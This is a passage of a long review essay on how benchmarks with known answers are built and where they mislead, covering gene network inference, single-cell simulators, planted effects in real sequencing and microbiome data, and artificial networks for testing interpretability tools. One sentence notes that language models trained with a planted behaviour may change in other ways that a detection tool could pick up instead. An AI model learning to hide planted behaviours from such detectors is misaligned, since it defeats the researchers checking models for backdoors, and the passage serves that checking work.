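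Comparing each score with chance gives a better test. If links are missing at random, a method's score and the score expected from a random list fall in the same proportion, so their ratio should not change. On the simulated network, 4,012 of roughly 320,000 possible links were real, so a random list would have an AUPR of about 0.0125. GENIE3's score was about 23 times that. On yeast, Sławek and Arodź list three methods with AUROCs of almost exactly 0.5, the level of a random order, and AUPRs of 0.017 or 0.018. GENIE3's 0.021 is only about 1.2 times as high. Randomly missing links cannot account for the difference between these ratios.

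The yeast key relies on binding sites, so it could also contain wrong links. Or the expression data may not contain enough information. Most of these methods assume that a regulator's RNA level is related to the levels of its targets. Marbach and colleagues found that this was true in *E. coli* but not in yeast, where more regulation happens after the RNA is made. Checking this requires knowing which genes are linked, so the finding depends partly on the answer key.

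The choice of answer key can also change which methods appear to work. Passemiers and colleagues scored predictions for human white blood cells against two keys that came from different experiments and had little in common. On one of them, TIGRESS was the only method that did better than chance. With keys like these, a low score is weak evidence that a method has failed. But a high score on simulated data does not settle whether a method works on real cells, because it may be exploiting something found only in the simulated data.

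### CausalBench: real interventions without an answer key

Simulations had also suggested that knock-out data were extremely valuable. When Passemiers and colleagues removed them from DREAM4, PORTIA's overall score fell from 93.3 to 13.3 and GENIE3's from 32.3 to 1.8. This agrees with theory, because disabling a gene can reveal the direction of a link, which correlation alone cannot do.

By 2022, biologists had enough real data to test the same idea in human cells. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used two sets of about 163,000 cells each. In most cells, experimenters had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down one gene. They targeted 622 genes in one set and 383 in the other. About 11,000 cells in each set were untouched controls.

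Nobody knows the true network of these cells, so Chevalley and colleagues held back a fifth of the data and scored the methods on it. If a method predicted that gene A regulates gene B, they compared B's levels in cells where experimenters had turned down A with its levels in control cells. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which one set of values would have to shift to match the other. If B's levels were 4, 5 and 6 in three control cells and 2, 3 and 4 in three treated cells, the distance would be 2. A method scored well if the average distance across its predicted links was large.

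A method could do well on this measure by predicting only a few obvious links. So Chevalley and colleagues also sampled pairs of genes that the method had left unconnected, and counted how often turning down one gene significantly changed the other. They call this the false omission rate. It is the more relevant measure for anyone worried about missed links.

They found no major difference between methods that used the interventions and those that did not. The clearest comparison is between GES, which builds a network by adding and removing links to improve a score, and GIES, a version designed to use interventions. GIES did not beat GES on either data set. Two simple methods, GRNBoost (a relative of GENIE3) and sortnregress (which relies on how much each gene's level varies), did very well. On one data set, GRNBoost came first and sortnregress third. On the other, sortnregress came first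 and GRNBoost second.

Interventions may still be useful. DCDI-G, which uses them, came second and third. Most of the methods could not handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues had to split the genes into groups and analyse each one separately. This hides any regulator in a different group from its target and wastes some of the information in the interventions. The scoring also credits indirect effects. If A controls B only through C, a predicted link from A to B can still score well, so a method that is better at separating direct from indirect links may get little credit for it. Entrants in a later open contest made better use of the interventions, which suggests that the first methods had missed information in the data.

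Still, the result contradicts what researchers expected from simulations. Chevalley and colleagues argue that synthetic data tend to match the assumptions of the method being tested and cannot include complications nobody has thought of.

### Returning to simulation to find out why methods fail

Tests on real data show that a method fails, but usually not why, because many difficulties occur together. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) therefore went back to simulation in *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?* and introduced the difficulties one at a time. They simulated 25 genes in 800 cells and varied seven conditions, including dropout (zeros where the instrument failed to detect RNA), hidden factors that influence several genes at once, mixtures of cell types, feedback loops and the density of links.

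They tested six methods, among them Pearson correlation, which simply measures how closely two genes vary together, and NOTEARS, which fits a linear model of the whole network and forbids loops. These are some of the AUPR scores, ignoring the direction of the links:

| Method | No added difficulty | 80% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| GES | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| GENIE3 | 0.90 | about 0.23 |
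| Pearson correlation | 0.81 | 0.53 |

The methods designed to find causes were clearly better than simple correlation on clean data, but no better with heavy dropout, where GENIE3 did far worse. With sixteen hidden factors, all six methods scored between 0.59 and 0.70. Dense networks widened the gap between methods, with NOTEARS still scoring 0.95 while the next best fell to 0.72. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues conclude that dropout and hidden factors help explain why simple methods so often match sophisticated ones on real data.

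Methods with equal scores could also make different errors. In networks with many feedback loops, about 70% of NOTEARS's top predictions were correct and 3% had the direction reversed. Pearson correlation cannot determine direction, so its top predictions included equal shares of correct and reversed links, about 23% each.

Some of these findings depend on how the simulator works, just as the DREAM3 results did. The data come from a linear model with added noise, which is close to what NOTEARS and GES assume. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues chose this model so that nobody could blame a later failure on an unfair simulator. They also repeated the tests with a nonlinear model and found broadly similar patterns. But because the linear model suits these methods, the high scores on clean data are not evidence that causal methods are better in general.

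The simulated data may also reveal the direction of the links. Each gene's level is the sum of its regulators' effects plus the same amount of random noise, so variance tends to increase along a chain. If A has a variance of 1 and B equals 0.8 times A plus noise with a variance of 1, then B's variance is 0.64 + 1 = 1.64. If C depends on B in the same way, its variance is about 2.05. Sorting these genes by variance would put them in causal order. The version of GES in this study uses a variance ordering to decide which genes can regulate which. This may partly explain its success at identifying direction, just as knowing the type of noise helped the winner of DREAM3.

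The treatment of dropout is questionable too. The published equations centre expression levels on zero, so replacing a low value with zero turns it into an average one. In real RNA counts, zero is the lowest possible value. This difference could change which methods dropout harms most.

The study also can't explain the central CausalBench result, that methods using interventions gained so little from them, because none of its six methods uses interventions. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are far smaller than a real genome's, and that nobody has yet systematically linked the simulated difficulties to measurable properties of real data sets. Until someone does, we can't tell which difficulty matters most in a given set of cells.

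Even so, simulations are better used to find where a method fails than to rank methods, because a researcher can change one condition and hold the rest fixed. A method that fails on data that satisfy all its assumptions probably has a fault in its design or its code. Simulations can also reveal kinds of error to look for in real data. In DREAM3, many teams predicted false links between genes that shared a regulator, and Haury and colleagues found many errors of the same kind in TIGRESS's predictions from real *E. coli* data.

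Interpretability researchers could likewise add backup components to an artificial network one at a time and record when a circuit-finding tool starts to miss the real mechanism. To predict how well the tool would work on a large language model, they would also need to study the model itself to learn how much backup it has.

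## More realistic test data: fitted simulators and effects planted in real samples

The DREAM organisers took the wiring of their simulated networks from real species, but they chose the equations and the noise themselves, and the scores depended heavily on those choices. Biologists have tried to make test data more realistic either by estimating a simulator's settings from real data or by adding an effect of known size and location to real samples.

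### Sixteen simulators fitted to real cells

In *The shaky foundations of simulating single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Crowell, Morillo Leonardo and colleagues (2023) tested 16 programs that generate artificial single-cell data. Each program takes a real data set, estimates properties such as how strongly each gene is expressed and how much its expression varies, and generates new cells to match. The team fitted the programs to subsets of 12 published data sets, then checked whether the artificial cells resembled the real ones and whether comparing methods on the artificial cells led to the same conclusions as comparing them on the real ones.

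They measured resemblance by calculating a set of summaries for the real and the artificial data. Some describe genes, such as a gene's average expression or the share of cells in which it appears. Others describe cells, such as a cell's total RNA count or the similarity between two cells. A few describe the whole data set, such as how much of the variation in expression comes from differences between cell types. For each summary, they calculated the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the real and the artificial data. If 40% of real cells and 70% of artificial cells have fewer than 2,000 detected genes, and the gap is no wider at any other cutoff, the distance is 0.30.

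Three programs, ZINB-WaVE, scDesign2 and muscat, did best overall. Most programs reproduced the cell summaries poorly and did especially badly on the similarity between cells and the structure of the whole data set. The most popular simulator, splatter, ranked in the middle on most summaries. Crowell and colleagues had found it in 13 published benchmarks, more than all the other simulators combined.

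Only six of the 16 programs could imitate data with several cell types. With most of the others, the user has to start from one uniform group of cells and add differences by hand. This is less realistic, but the ground truth is clear because the user decides which genes differ. When a program copies the differences between real cell types, the user loses part of the ground truth because nobody knows the true causes of those differences.

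Crowell and colleagues next compared nine clustering methods, which sort cells into groups with similar expression. They scored each method with F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, against the known cell types in simulated data and the published cell labels in real data. Scores were consistently higher on simulated data, for every simulator. Rankings of the methods on simulated data correlated only weakly with rankings on real data, and they also differed between simulators. One simulator, SCRIP, gave almost identical scores and rankings after being fitted to several different data sets, so the fitting had made little difference.

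Some of this gap may come from the labels in the real data, which are the original researchers' judgements about which cells belong together. Some of those judgements may be wrong, and if the researchers used clustering software to make them, similar software could score better than it should. But problems with the labels can't explain why the simulators gave different results from each other.

Simulation worked better for testing batch correction methods. A batch is a group of samples that a laboratory processes together, and technical differences between batches can look like biological ones. Crowell and colleagues compared six methods for removing these differences. Simulated data tended to overstate the methods' performance somewhat, but for most simulators the scores correlated well with those on real data.

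### Why the most realistic simulators did not give the best rankings

The programs that made the most realistic cells were not always the most useful for comparing methods. Muscat was among the best at imitating real data, but its rankings of both clustering and batch-correction methods were rather inconsistent with the real ones. SPsimSeq was mediocre at imitation, yet it gave the most faithful ranking of batch-correction methods. (It cannot simulate several cell types, so it was not part of the clustering test.)

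The likely reason is that the overall realism score averages many summaries, some of which measure nearly the same thing. For example, a gene's average expression correlates almost perfectly with the share of cells in which it appears, so a simulator that gets one right gets credit for both. Batch correction, however, depends on how the batches differ from one another, and a simulator can reproduce each batch accurately but still get those differences wrong. Crowell and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows which summaries matter for which task.

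A more direct approach is to check whether simulated data lead to the same conclusions as real data. Kohnert and Kreutz (2025), in *Computational Study Protocol*, planned to do this for an earlier comparison of 14 statistical tests on 38 real microbiome data sets. (A microbiome is the community of microbes living in a place such as the human gut.) They extracted 27 conclusions from that comparison and planned to simulate a copy of every data set with two programs, then see which conclusions held. They fixed the criteria in advance, and for 18 of the 27, the conclusion had to hold in 95% of cases. They also planned to measure 46 characteristics of the data to see which mismatches between real and simulated data affected the results.

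Success would show that the statistical tests behave similarly on real and simulated data, but not that any of them is correct, because the earlier comparison had no ground truth. It could only measure how many microbes each test flagged and how much the tests agreed.

Artificial neural networks raise the same problem. A test network whose weights resemble those of ordinary networks is a more realistic test only if the resemblance extends to whatever makes an interpretability tool succeed or fail.

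### The case for simulating anyway

In *Access to ground truth at unconstrained size makes simulated data as indispensable*, Sandve and Greiff (2022) object to treating simulated data as second best. They were responding to a requirement by the journal *Bioinformatics* that papers on new methods include "actual biological data". They argue that in many areas the available experimental data sets are so small that the uncertainty in a method's score exceeds the differences between competing methods. Requiring such data could lead authors to draw conclusions that the data cannot support.

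They also point out that a reader who suspects researchers of tuning a method to one small data set usually cannot collect another. If the researchers used a simulator, the reader can generate fresh data to check, and can also vary the conditions, whereas experimental data often cover only one condition. Experimental data may also contain accidental correlations, perhaps from a poor study design, and the highest-scoring method may be exploiting them.

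Sandve and Greiff's example of a success is the long short-term memory network, a type of neural network for sequences. Its inventors tested it only on synthetic tasks in 1997, and it later proved useful on many kinds of real data, so real data are not always necessary for recognising a good idea. But Sandve and Greiff chose the example knowing how it turned out, and a method that did well on synthetic tasks but failed on real data would be much less famous.

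But they say simulated data must reflect the biology relevant to the method. Where experimental data are scarce, they suggest calibrating the simulator with whatever data exist. Calibration may not be enough, though. Crowell and colleagues fitted all 16 of their programs to real data, and the clustering rankings still did not carry over.

The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Crowell and colleagues also call simulations indispensable, and Sandve and Greiff want authors to use both simulated and real data wherever possible. Sandve and Greiff distinguish reliability (others can reproduce a score) from validity (the test contains the signals and noise found in real biology). Simulating more cells improves reliability but not validity, so a ranking based on a million simulated cells can be very precise and still be wrong for real tissue.

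### Planting a known effect in real material

Crowell and colleagues write that "the most truthful model for real data is real data". Semi-synthetic designs follow this principle by starting with real data and changing only a small part of it.

Some of these changes are made in the laboratory, where biologists can add a known amount of foreign RNA to a sample before sequencing, then check whether the software reports the right amount. *Community-wide hackathons to identify central themes in single-cell multi-omics* (Lê Cao, Abadi and colleagues, 2021) describes two other designs, mixing cells in known proportions and diluting a sample in steps to imitate cells of different sizes. Mangul and colleagues advise that mixtures of known microbes, or mock communities, include close relatives with similar DNA in varying proportions, since software can easily tell very different microbes apart. In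 all these designs the measurement errors are real, because the material has gone through a real instrument.

Other changes happen in the data file. Cancer researchers look for a tumour's mutations by comparing its DNA with DNA from the same patient's healthy cells. Nobody has a complete list of the mutations in any real tumour, so researchers use a program called BAMSurgeon to create tumours with a known list:

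1. They take sequencing reads (short stretches of DNA) from one real cell line and divide them randomly into two sets.
2. They leave one set alone, to serve as the healthy sample.
3. In the other set, they choose positions in the genome and change the DNA letter there in some of the reads. If 40 reads cover a position and they want the mutation in a quarter of the DNA, they change about 10.
4. They match the changed reads to the genome again and put them back among the others.

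*A database of simulated tumor genomes towards accurate detection* points out that the result keeps the errors that real sample preparation and sequencing machines introduce. Both sets come from the same cells, so any mutation a program reports that is not on the list is almost certainly a false alarm.

Larger mutations, such as a long deletion or a reversed stretch of DNA, are harder to plant because they affect whole reads. Lee, Ewing and colleagues (2018), in *Combining accurate tumor genome simulation with crowdsourcing*, extended BAMSurgeon to handle them. The new version joins the reads from a region into one longer sequence, rearranges it, and generates artificial reads from the result. The surrounding data are still real, but the evidence for the mutation is simulated. The program skips any region where it cannot build a long enough sequence from consistent reads. Mutation-finding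 software may also perform poorly in those regions, so the planted mutations could be easier to find than real ones.

Lee and colleagues checked whether the choice of background affected the results. They divided the reads differently, used another program to match them to the genome, and switched to another cell line. The ranking of four mutation-finding programs barely changed, though two with nearly equal scores swapped places on the second cell line. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on the quirks of one data set. But every version contained mutations planted in the same way, so the test does not show whether the ranking holds for real tumours.

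### Realistic planting in gut microbes

Wirbel, Essex and colleagues (2024), in *A realistic benchmark for differential abundance testing and confounder adjustment*, tried more thoroughly to check that planted data look real. They studied statistical tests for finding which microbes differ between sick and healthy people. They randomly split gut samples from healthy adults into two groups and planted an effect in a random 10% of the microbes. For these microbes, they multiplied the counts in one group by a constant, moved some of the non-zero counts from one group to the other, or did both.

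They moved counts because patients and healthy people can differ in how many of them carry a bacterium, as well as in how abundant it is. For example, *Fusobacterium nucleatum*, a well-known marker of colorectal cancer, is only moderately more abundant in patients but is present in many more of them. Wirbel and colleagues compared their planted effects with the differences seen in colorectal cancer and Crohn's disease, and kept multipliers below 10 because larger ones were unrealistic.

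They also trained a classifier to distinguish real samples from artificial ones. It could recognise data from almost all of the older simulators nearly perfectly, but not the samples with planted effects. This is a stricter test than comparing a few averages, because a classifier can pick up any combination of differences. However, 90% of the microbes in the planted data had not been chosen to carry an effect, so the samples were bound to look realistic overall. The classifier's failure is weaker evidence that the planted differences resemble those a disease would cause. Crowell and colleagues doubt that multiplying the values of selected genes imitates real biological differences, and the same doubt applies to microbes.

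Even so, the extra realism changed which tests performed best. Wirbel and colleagues compared 19 statistical tests. On the planted data, the best were mostly classical tests such as the t-test, and many of the specialised ones reported too many false differences. In the worst case, about 80% of a method's reported differences were false. Data simulated from a negative binomial distribution, a standard model for counts, gave an almost entirely different ranking, with two specialised methods, ZicoSeq and metagenomeSeq, at the top.

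Researchers can also plant a decoy. Earlier studies had linked certain gut microbes to type 2 diabetes, but some of these microbes were responding to metformin, a drug that many diabetics take. Wirbel and colleagues imitated this by planting a second effect, representing a drug, in other microbes and making it more common in the "sick" group. When the drug and disease were moderately linked, tests that ignored the drug had a false discovery rate of about 40%, while tests that adjusted for it generally stayed close to the intended rate.

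The task determines which properties of the real data a simulation should keep and which it should change. *Semisynthetic simulation for microbiome data analysis* gives a separate recipe for each task. To test software that infers networks among microbes, for example, the recipe keeps the real effects of body weight and sequencing depth but replaces the correlations between microbes with known ones. This partly answers Crowell and colleagues' question about which properties matter, although the answer relies on the designer's judgement rather than on a test.

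### A dispute about how to plant an effect

Planting effects in real samples can go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. The clearest example began with *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2022), which examined software for finding genes whose activity differs between two conditions, called differentially expressed genes. The two most popular programs, DESeq2 and edgeR, were designed for experiments with only two or three samples per condition and assume that the counts follow a negative binomial distribution. Li and colleagues asked whether they still worked on studies with a hundred samples or more.

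One data set came from 109 melanoma samples, 51 taken before treatment with the drug nivolumab and 58 during it. DESeq2 found 144 differentially expressed genes and edgeR found 319, but only 36 were on both lists. Li and colleagues then shuffled the "before" and "during" labels 1,000 times. Shuffling removes any real link between the labels and the genes, so every gene a program then reports is a false positive. In 85% of the shuffles DESeq2 reported more genes than it had with the correct labels, and edgeR did so in 79%. Many of the false positives had roles in the immune system, which nivolumab acts on, so they looked biologically plausible.

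Outliers were the likely cause. Every gene that the programs often reported by mistake had some extreme values that did not fit the assumed distribution. Li and colleagues recommended the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the samples by a gene's expression and checks whether one group tends to rank higher, so an outlier affects the result only through its rank.

Shuffling the labels removes any real differences, so it can reveal false alarms but not misses. To measure both, Li and colleagues built semi-synthetic data from 12 other data sets, including one that compared two regions of the heart, with 372 and 386 samples. They listed the genes that all six methods in their comparison found at an extremely strict threshold, and treated these as truly different. They kept the original counts for a random half of the listed genes. For all the remaining genes, they shuffled the counts across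 all the samples, which removed any difference between the two regions.

In the heart data, the Wilcoxon test was the only one of the six methods that consistently kept its false discovery rate (the average share of reported genes that are false positives) below the chosen limit. The methods that failed included dearseq, a newer method that its developers had presented as a solution to this problem.

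Three of those developers helped write a reply, *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations* (Hejblum, Ba and colleagues, 2024). In it, they agreed that DESeq2 and edgeR were unreliable on large studies, but traced the apparent failure of the other methods to the way Li and colleagues had made their data. The problem was in normalisation, a routine adjustment for differences in how many reads each sample yields. The simplest way to normalise is to divide each gene's count by the sample's total, called its library size.

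Suppose the genes that Li and colleagues left alone together average 600 reads per sample in one heart region and 200 in the other. After shuffling, all the other genes together average 800 reads in both regions, so the totals are 1,400 and 1,000. A shuffled gene that averages 10 reads in each region should show no difference. But normalisation converts its counts to 7.1 per thousand reads in the first region and 10 per thousand in the second, so it looks 40% more active in the second. With hundreds of samples, a statistical test will detect a far smaller difference than this. The difference does exist in the normalised data, but detecting it counts as a false positive under the answer key.

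Li and colleagues had normalised the data for the other five methods but not for the Wilcoxon test. When Hejblum and colleagues gave the Wilcoxon test the same normalised data, its false discovery rate also exceeded the limit. When they then normalised the counts before shuffling them, the Wilcoxon test, dearseq, limma-voom and NOISeq all stayed within the limit on the full heart data.

Four of the five original authors replied in Ge, Li and colleagues (2024), *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"*. They accepted that the comparison had been "unintentionally biased". They had noticed that normalising after the shuffle created false discoveries, so they left it out of the Wilcoxon test. They kept it in the other five methods because it is built into the software and most people use the default settings. This resembles the uneven effort that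 Buchka and colleagues describe, although the team had developed none of the six methods.

Ge and colleagues also confirmed the effect on fresh simulated data. With a limit of 5%, the Wilcoxon test's false discovery rate was 3.5% without normalisation and 7.9% with it.

The two teams still disagree about the best repair:

| Order of steps | Effect on genes that should show no difference | Drawback |
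|---|---|---|
| Shuffle, then normalise | Many appear to differ | The answer key is wrong for the data under test |
| Shuffle, without normalising | None | Nobody would normally analyse real samples this way |
| Normalise, then shuffle | None | Some programs accept only raw counts, so researchers must alter them |

Ge and colleagues prefer leaving out normalisation, while Hejblum and colleagues prefer normalising first. The choice matters less than the dispute might suggest. Even in Hejblum and colleagues' results, dearseq needs large samples to control false discoveries, whereas Ge and colleagues found that the Wilcoxon test kept them within the limit at every sample size. With large samples and normalised data, dearseq's faster version finds slightly more true genes than the Wilcoxon test, and dearseq can also handle more complicated experiments.

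The original warning about DESeq2 and edgeR still holds, because it came from data in which no gene had a real effect. Both groups in those data were random mixtures of the same samples, so their library sizes did not differ systematically. The claim that only the Wilcoxon test can be trusted on large studies is not supported. The figures for how many true genes each method finds also warrant caution under any of the three schemes, because the list of true genes contains only those that all six methods had already found at a very strict threshold. It leaves out genes with subtle differences, on which the methods are most likely to disagree.

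In another reply, *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods*, Yang, Zhang and Chen (2024) reduced the effect of outliers by lowering each gene's most extreme values to its 93rd percentile before running the programs. On shuffled data, this cut the average number of false positives by 99.8% for edgeR and 98.2% for DESeq2. Ge and colleagues responded with semi-synthetic data drawn from the negative binomial distribution that both programs assume, so the data had no outliers relative to that distribution. Both programs still exceeded the limit, with or without the adjustment. Outliers therefore probably explain much, but not all, of the problem.

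### The act of planting can leave a trace

Li and colleagues meant to preserve differences only in certain genes. But those genes also contributed to each sample's library size, so normalisation spread their effect to thousands of other genes. Wirbel and colleagues deliberately produced a similar distortion by multiplying the counts of the chosen microbes in only one group, then cutting every sample back to its original total. The chosen microbes now took up more of that total, so all the others appeared to decline. As the planted effects grew, the false discovery rate rose for every method. They avoided this in their main benchmark by alternating the planted increases between the two groups.

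A trace can also make a method look better than it is. If the artificial reads that BAMSurgeon generates for a large deletion had a slightly different error rate from the real reads around them, a program could learn to find planted deletions by that difference. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be harder to catch than the mistake in the heart data, because nobody has the same incentive to investigate a high score. Li and colleagues' design made established methods look bad, which gave the developers of one of them a reason to investigate.

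After planting an effect at full strength, researchers should check whether everything that was supposed to stay the same did. In the heart data, comparing the shuffled genes before and after normalisation would have revealed the shift. Running the whole procedure with an effect of zero, as Wirbel and colleagues did by including a multiplier of one, is a weaker safeguard. It would have missed the shift, which arose only when some genes kept their real differences. Researchers should also give every method the same input, or at least report any difference in how they prepared it.

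Language models with a planted behaviour need the same check, because the training that plants it can also change other things in the model, and a tool might detect those changes instead.

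## Artificial systems built with known workings

Researchers who plant an effect in real material know only the part they planted. If people designed the whole system, there is a record of what each part does, so researchers can check a method's explanation part by part.

### Neuroscience methods on a microchip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) connect, so a computer can simulate it exactly. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up three video games, which they treated as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours.

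| Method | What it returned | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 stopped one or two | No transistor is specific to a game; each helps with simple steps such as addition |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong "tuning" to brightness | None of the five published examples relates directly to brightness |
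| Sort transistors by their connections | Several types | One physical type |
| Test whether one region's past activity predicts another's (Granger causality) | The registers, which store data, influence the accumulator, which holds results | Correct, but in one game the method missed the influence in the other direction |
| Reduce all the activity to six signals | Signals that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

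Some of these findings are true, but they leave out the explanation in any computing textbook, that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. Jonas and Kording judged the results against that explanation without scoring any method, so a neuroscientist could object that nobody expects one method to produce all of it.

Jonas and Kording accept the objection that a brain is not a processor, but they see little reason to think the methods would work better on brains. The chip should be easier to analyse, since it has one kind of transistor and no randomness, and experimenters can reach every part of it. They concede that the games were a poor choice of behaviour for the experiment that disabled transistors, because each game involves many computations at once. Disabling transistors might have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic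 operation.

*A dynamical perspective*, a review of single-cell research, suggests that the study of gene regulation also has a great deal of data but few satisfying accounts of the underlying networks. The "Donkey Kong transistor" is a warning for interpretability too. Wang and colleagues disabled attention heads in much the same way, and a head that one task depends on may do something far more general.

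### Compiling a program into a network

A 1970s processor has little in common with a language model. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that produces a closer match. It turns a short program into a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations roughly correspond to a transformer's parts. One example calculates, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

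The compiler works in six steps:

1. It traces the program and draws a graph of its operations.
2. It lists every value that each operation could produce.
3. It translates each operation into a ready-made block. Operations that combine information from different positions become attention heads, and operations on a single position become MLPs (layers that process each position separately).
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after the ones it depends on.
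5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, the running record that each layer reads from and writes to.
6. It fills in the weights.

The network for the "x" program has a residual stream with 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current letter is an "x", and one holds the fraction. Anyone with the list of labels can read the computation straight from the activations.

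Trained networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap (superposition). In a compiled network, features don't overlap, most weights and activations are zero, and attention heads either select a position fully or ignore it. A tool could therefore do well on compiled networks by looking for whatever is not zero, but this method would be useless on a trained network.

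Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" network still worked with six dimensions. A network for sorting numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction. It had apparently started to store each number's target position as a single quantity instead of a choice among separate slots. Making the network more realistic had therefore removed some of the ground truth, because the original program no longer described it exactly.

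### Training a network to follow a known circuit

*InterpBench* instead trains an ordinary-looking network to follow a compiled one. The training relies on swapping internal records between inputs. For example, while a network processes "xacx", researchers can replace its record of which letters are "x" with the record from "caac", which contains none. If the network uses that record to calculate the fraction of letters that are "x", its answer should now be 0 at every position.

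1. The researchers take a compiled network as the reference and create a new network with more attention heads. They assign each component of the known circuit to a component in the same layer of the new network and leave some heads unassigned.
2. They make the same swap in both networks and penalise the new one if its output differs from the reference's.
3. They swap the activations of an unassigned component and penalise the network if its output is no longer the correct answer for the original text.
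4. They penalise wrong answers on ordinary runs without swaps.
5. They stop when the network passes both kinds of swap test every time on new inputs.

An earlier training method lacked step 3. Networks trained that way passed the swap tests for the assigned components, but unassigned components also affected the output, so the assigned ones were not the whole mechanism.

The collection contains 86 networks, including one that follows a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit. To check realism, the researchers compared the weights in one layer with those of an ordinary network trained on the same task, and found very similar distributions. They also ran ACDC, a circuit-finding method, on compiled, semi-synthetic and ordinary networks, then disabled every component it rejected. As they varied how strict ACDC was, the semi-synthetic networks' accuracy changed more like that of the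 ordinary networks than the compiled networks' accuracy did. Both checks concern tiny networks that perform one task, so they are weak evidence that the semi-synthetic networks resemble a language model.

The researchers then tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which intervenes on connections directly, scored significantly higher than two versions of subnetwork probing and a method called edge attribution patching. All three rely on gradients (estimates of how the output would respond to tiny changes). A version of attribution patching with more careful gradient estimates was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not found a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. On *InterpBench*, a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from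 the simpler version of subnetwork probing about 74% of the time.

This ranking calls for caution. The networks had very small gradients, possibly because the researchers had trained them to pass every swap test, and this could have put the gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. One of the benchmark's four authors, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, had also helped develop ACDC, so the benchmark is not a neutral comparison in Boulesteix and colleagues' sense.

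The circuits may not be quite complete. When the researchers set unassigned components to zero, some outputs changed. Step 3 only prevents a component from contributing something that varies with the input. If a head always adds 5, swapping in its activation from another text changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes something that the rest of the network may need. Many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test because of cases like this. Still, whether such a head belongs to the circuit depends on the definition of a circuit.

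### When the simulation's design changes the verdict

Biologists who interpret neural networks have seen a method pass a simple artificial test and then fail a more realistic one. In *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models in Regulatory Genomics*, Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) tested attribution methods, the importance-scoring tools that Zhou and colleagues later compared. Prakash's team started with real DNA sequences and located the motifs, short patterns to which regulatory proteins bind. They shuffled the sequences to destroy any patterns they had not detected, then put the motifs they had found back in their original places. After training networks to recognise DNA that is active in a given cell type, they checked whether each attribution method ranked the letters inside motifs highest.

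A method based on GradCAM, a technique from computer vision, did poorly. Another team, Zheng and colleagues, had earlier reported good results for it on a simpler simulation, in which the sequences to recognise contained one motif at a random position. The motif's core is six letters long, and the filters (small pattern detectors) in the network's first layer covered eight, so a single filter could probably recognise it.

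GradCAM gives each filter one weight for the whole sequence, which is fine if a match has the same effect everywhere. In real DNA, a motif's effect can depend on whether it lies near the centre and which other motifs are nearby. The more realistic data preserved those patterns, but the simpler simulation left them out, so it did not test GradCAM under the condition where it fails.

DeepLIFT, which two of the three authors had helped invent, scored best. Their involvement is a reason to discount its first place, but not the GradCAM result, which follows from how GradCAM works.

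As in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, the answer key records where the motifs are, not which ones the network uses. The method that changes one letter at a time scored slightly below DeepLIFT, but Prakash and colleagues suggest that it may have correctly ignored motifs that had no effect. The networks' AUPR was only between 0.36 and 0.54, so they had probably not learned everything in the data. Tracr and *InterpBench* avoid this problem because their answer keys describe the network itself.

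### Artificial activations for sparse autoencoders

The networks in *InterpBench* have too few features for a meaningful test of sparse autoencoders, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate activations directly, without a network. They define 16,384 features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. For each sample, a program chooses which features are active, about 34 on average, multiplies each one's direction by a random strength, and adds the results. Some features tend to occur together. Others form hierarchies, in which a feature can be active only when its parent is, as "golden retriever" would require "dog".

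The researchers trained five autoencoder designs, each with a dictionary of 4,096 entries, and measured how well each entry detected its closest true feature. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974. The classifiers had the advantage of labels, but their score shows that the information needed to detect the features was present.

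Another design, Matching Pursuit, reconstructed the activations best but was poor at recovering the true features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved while its recovery of features got worse. On a real language model, researchers could have measured only the improvement in reconstruction, because they would not have known the true features.

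Sparse autoencoders assume that features are directions that add together, and this artificial system is built so that they are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a design that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. This is a good argument, but they also conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders rather than the assumption. Their experiment shows that the autoencoders have faults even when the assumption is true. It can't show whether the assumption holds in real models, where both problems could exist.

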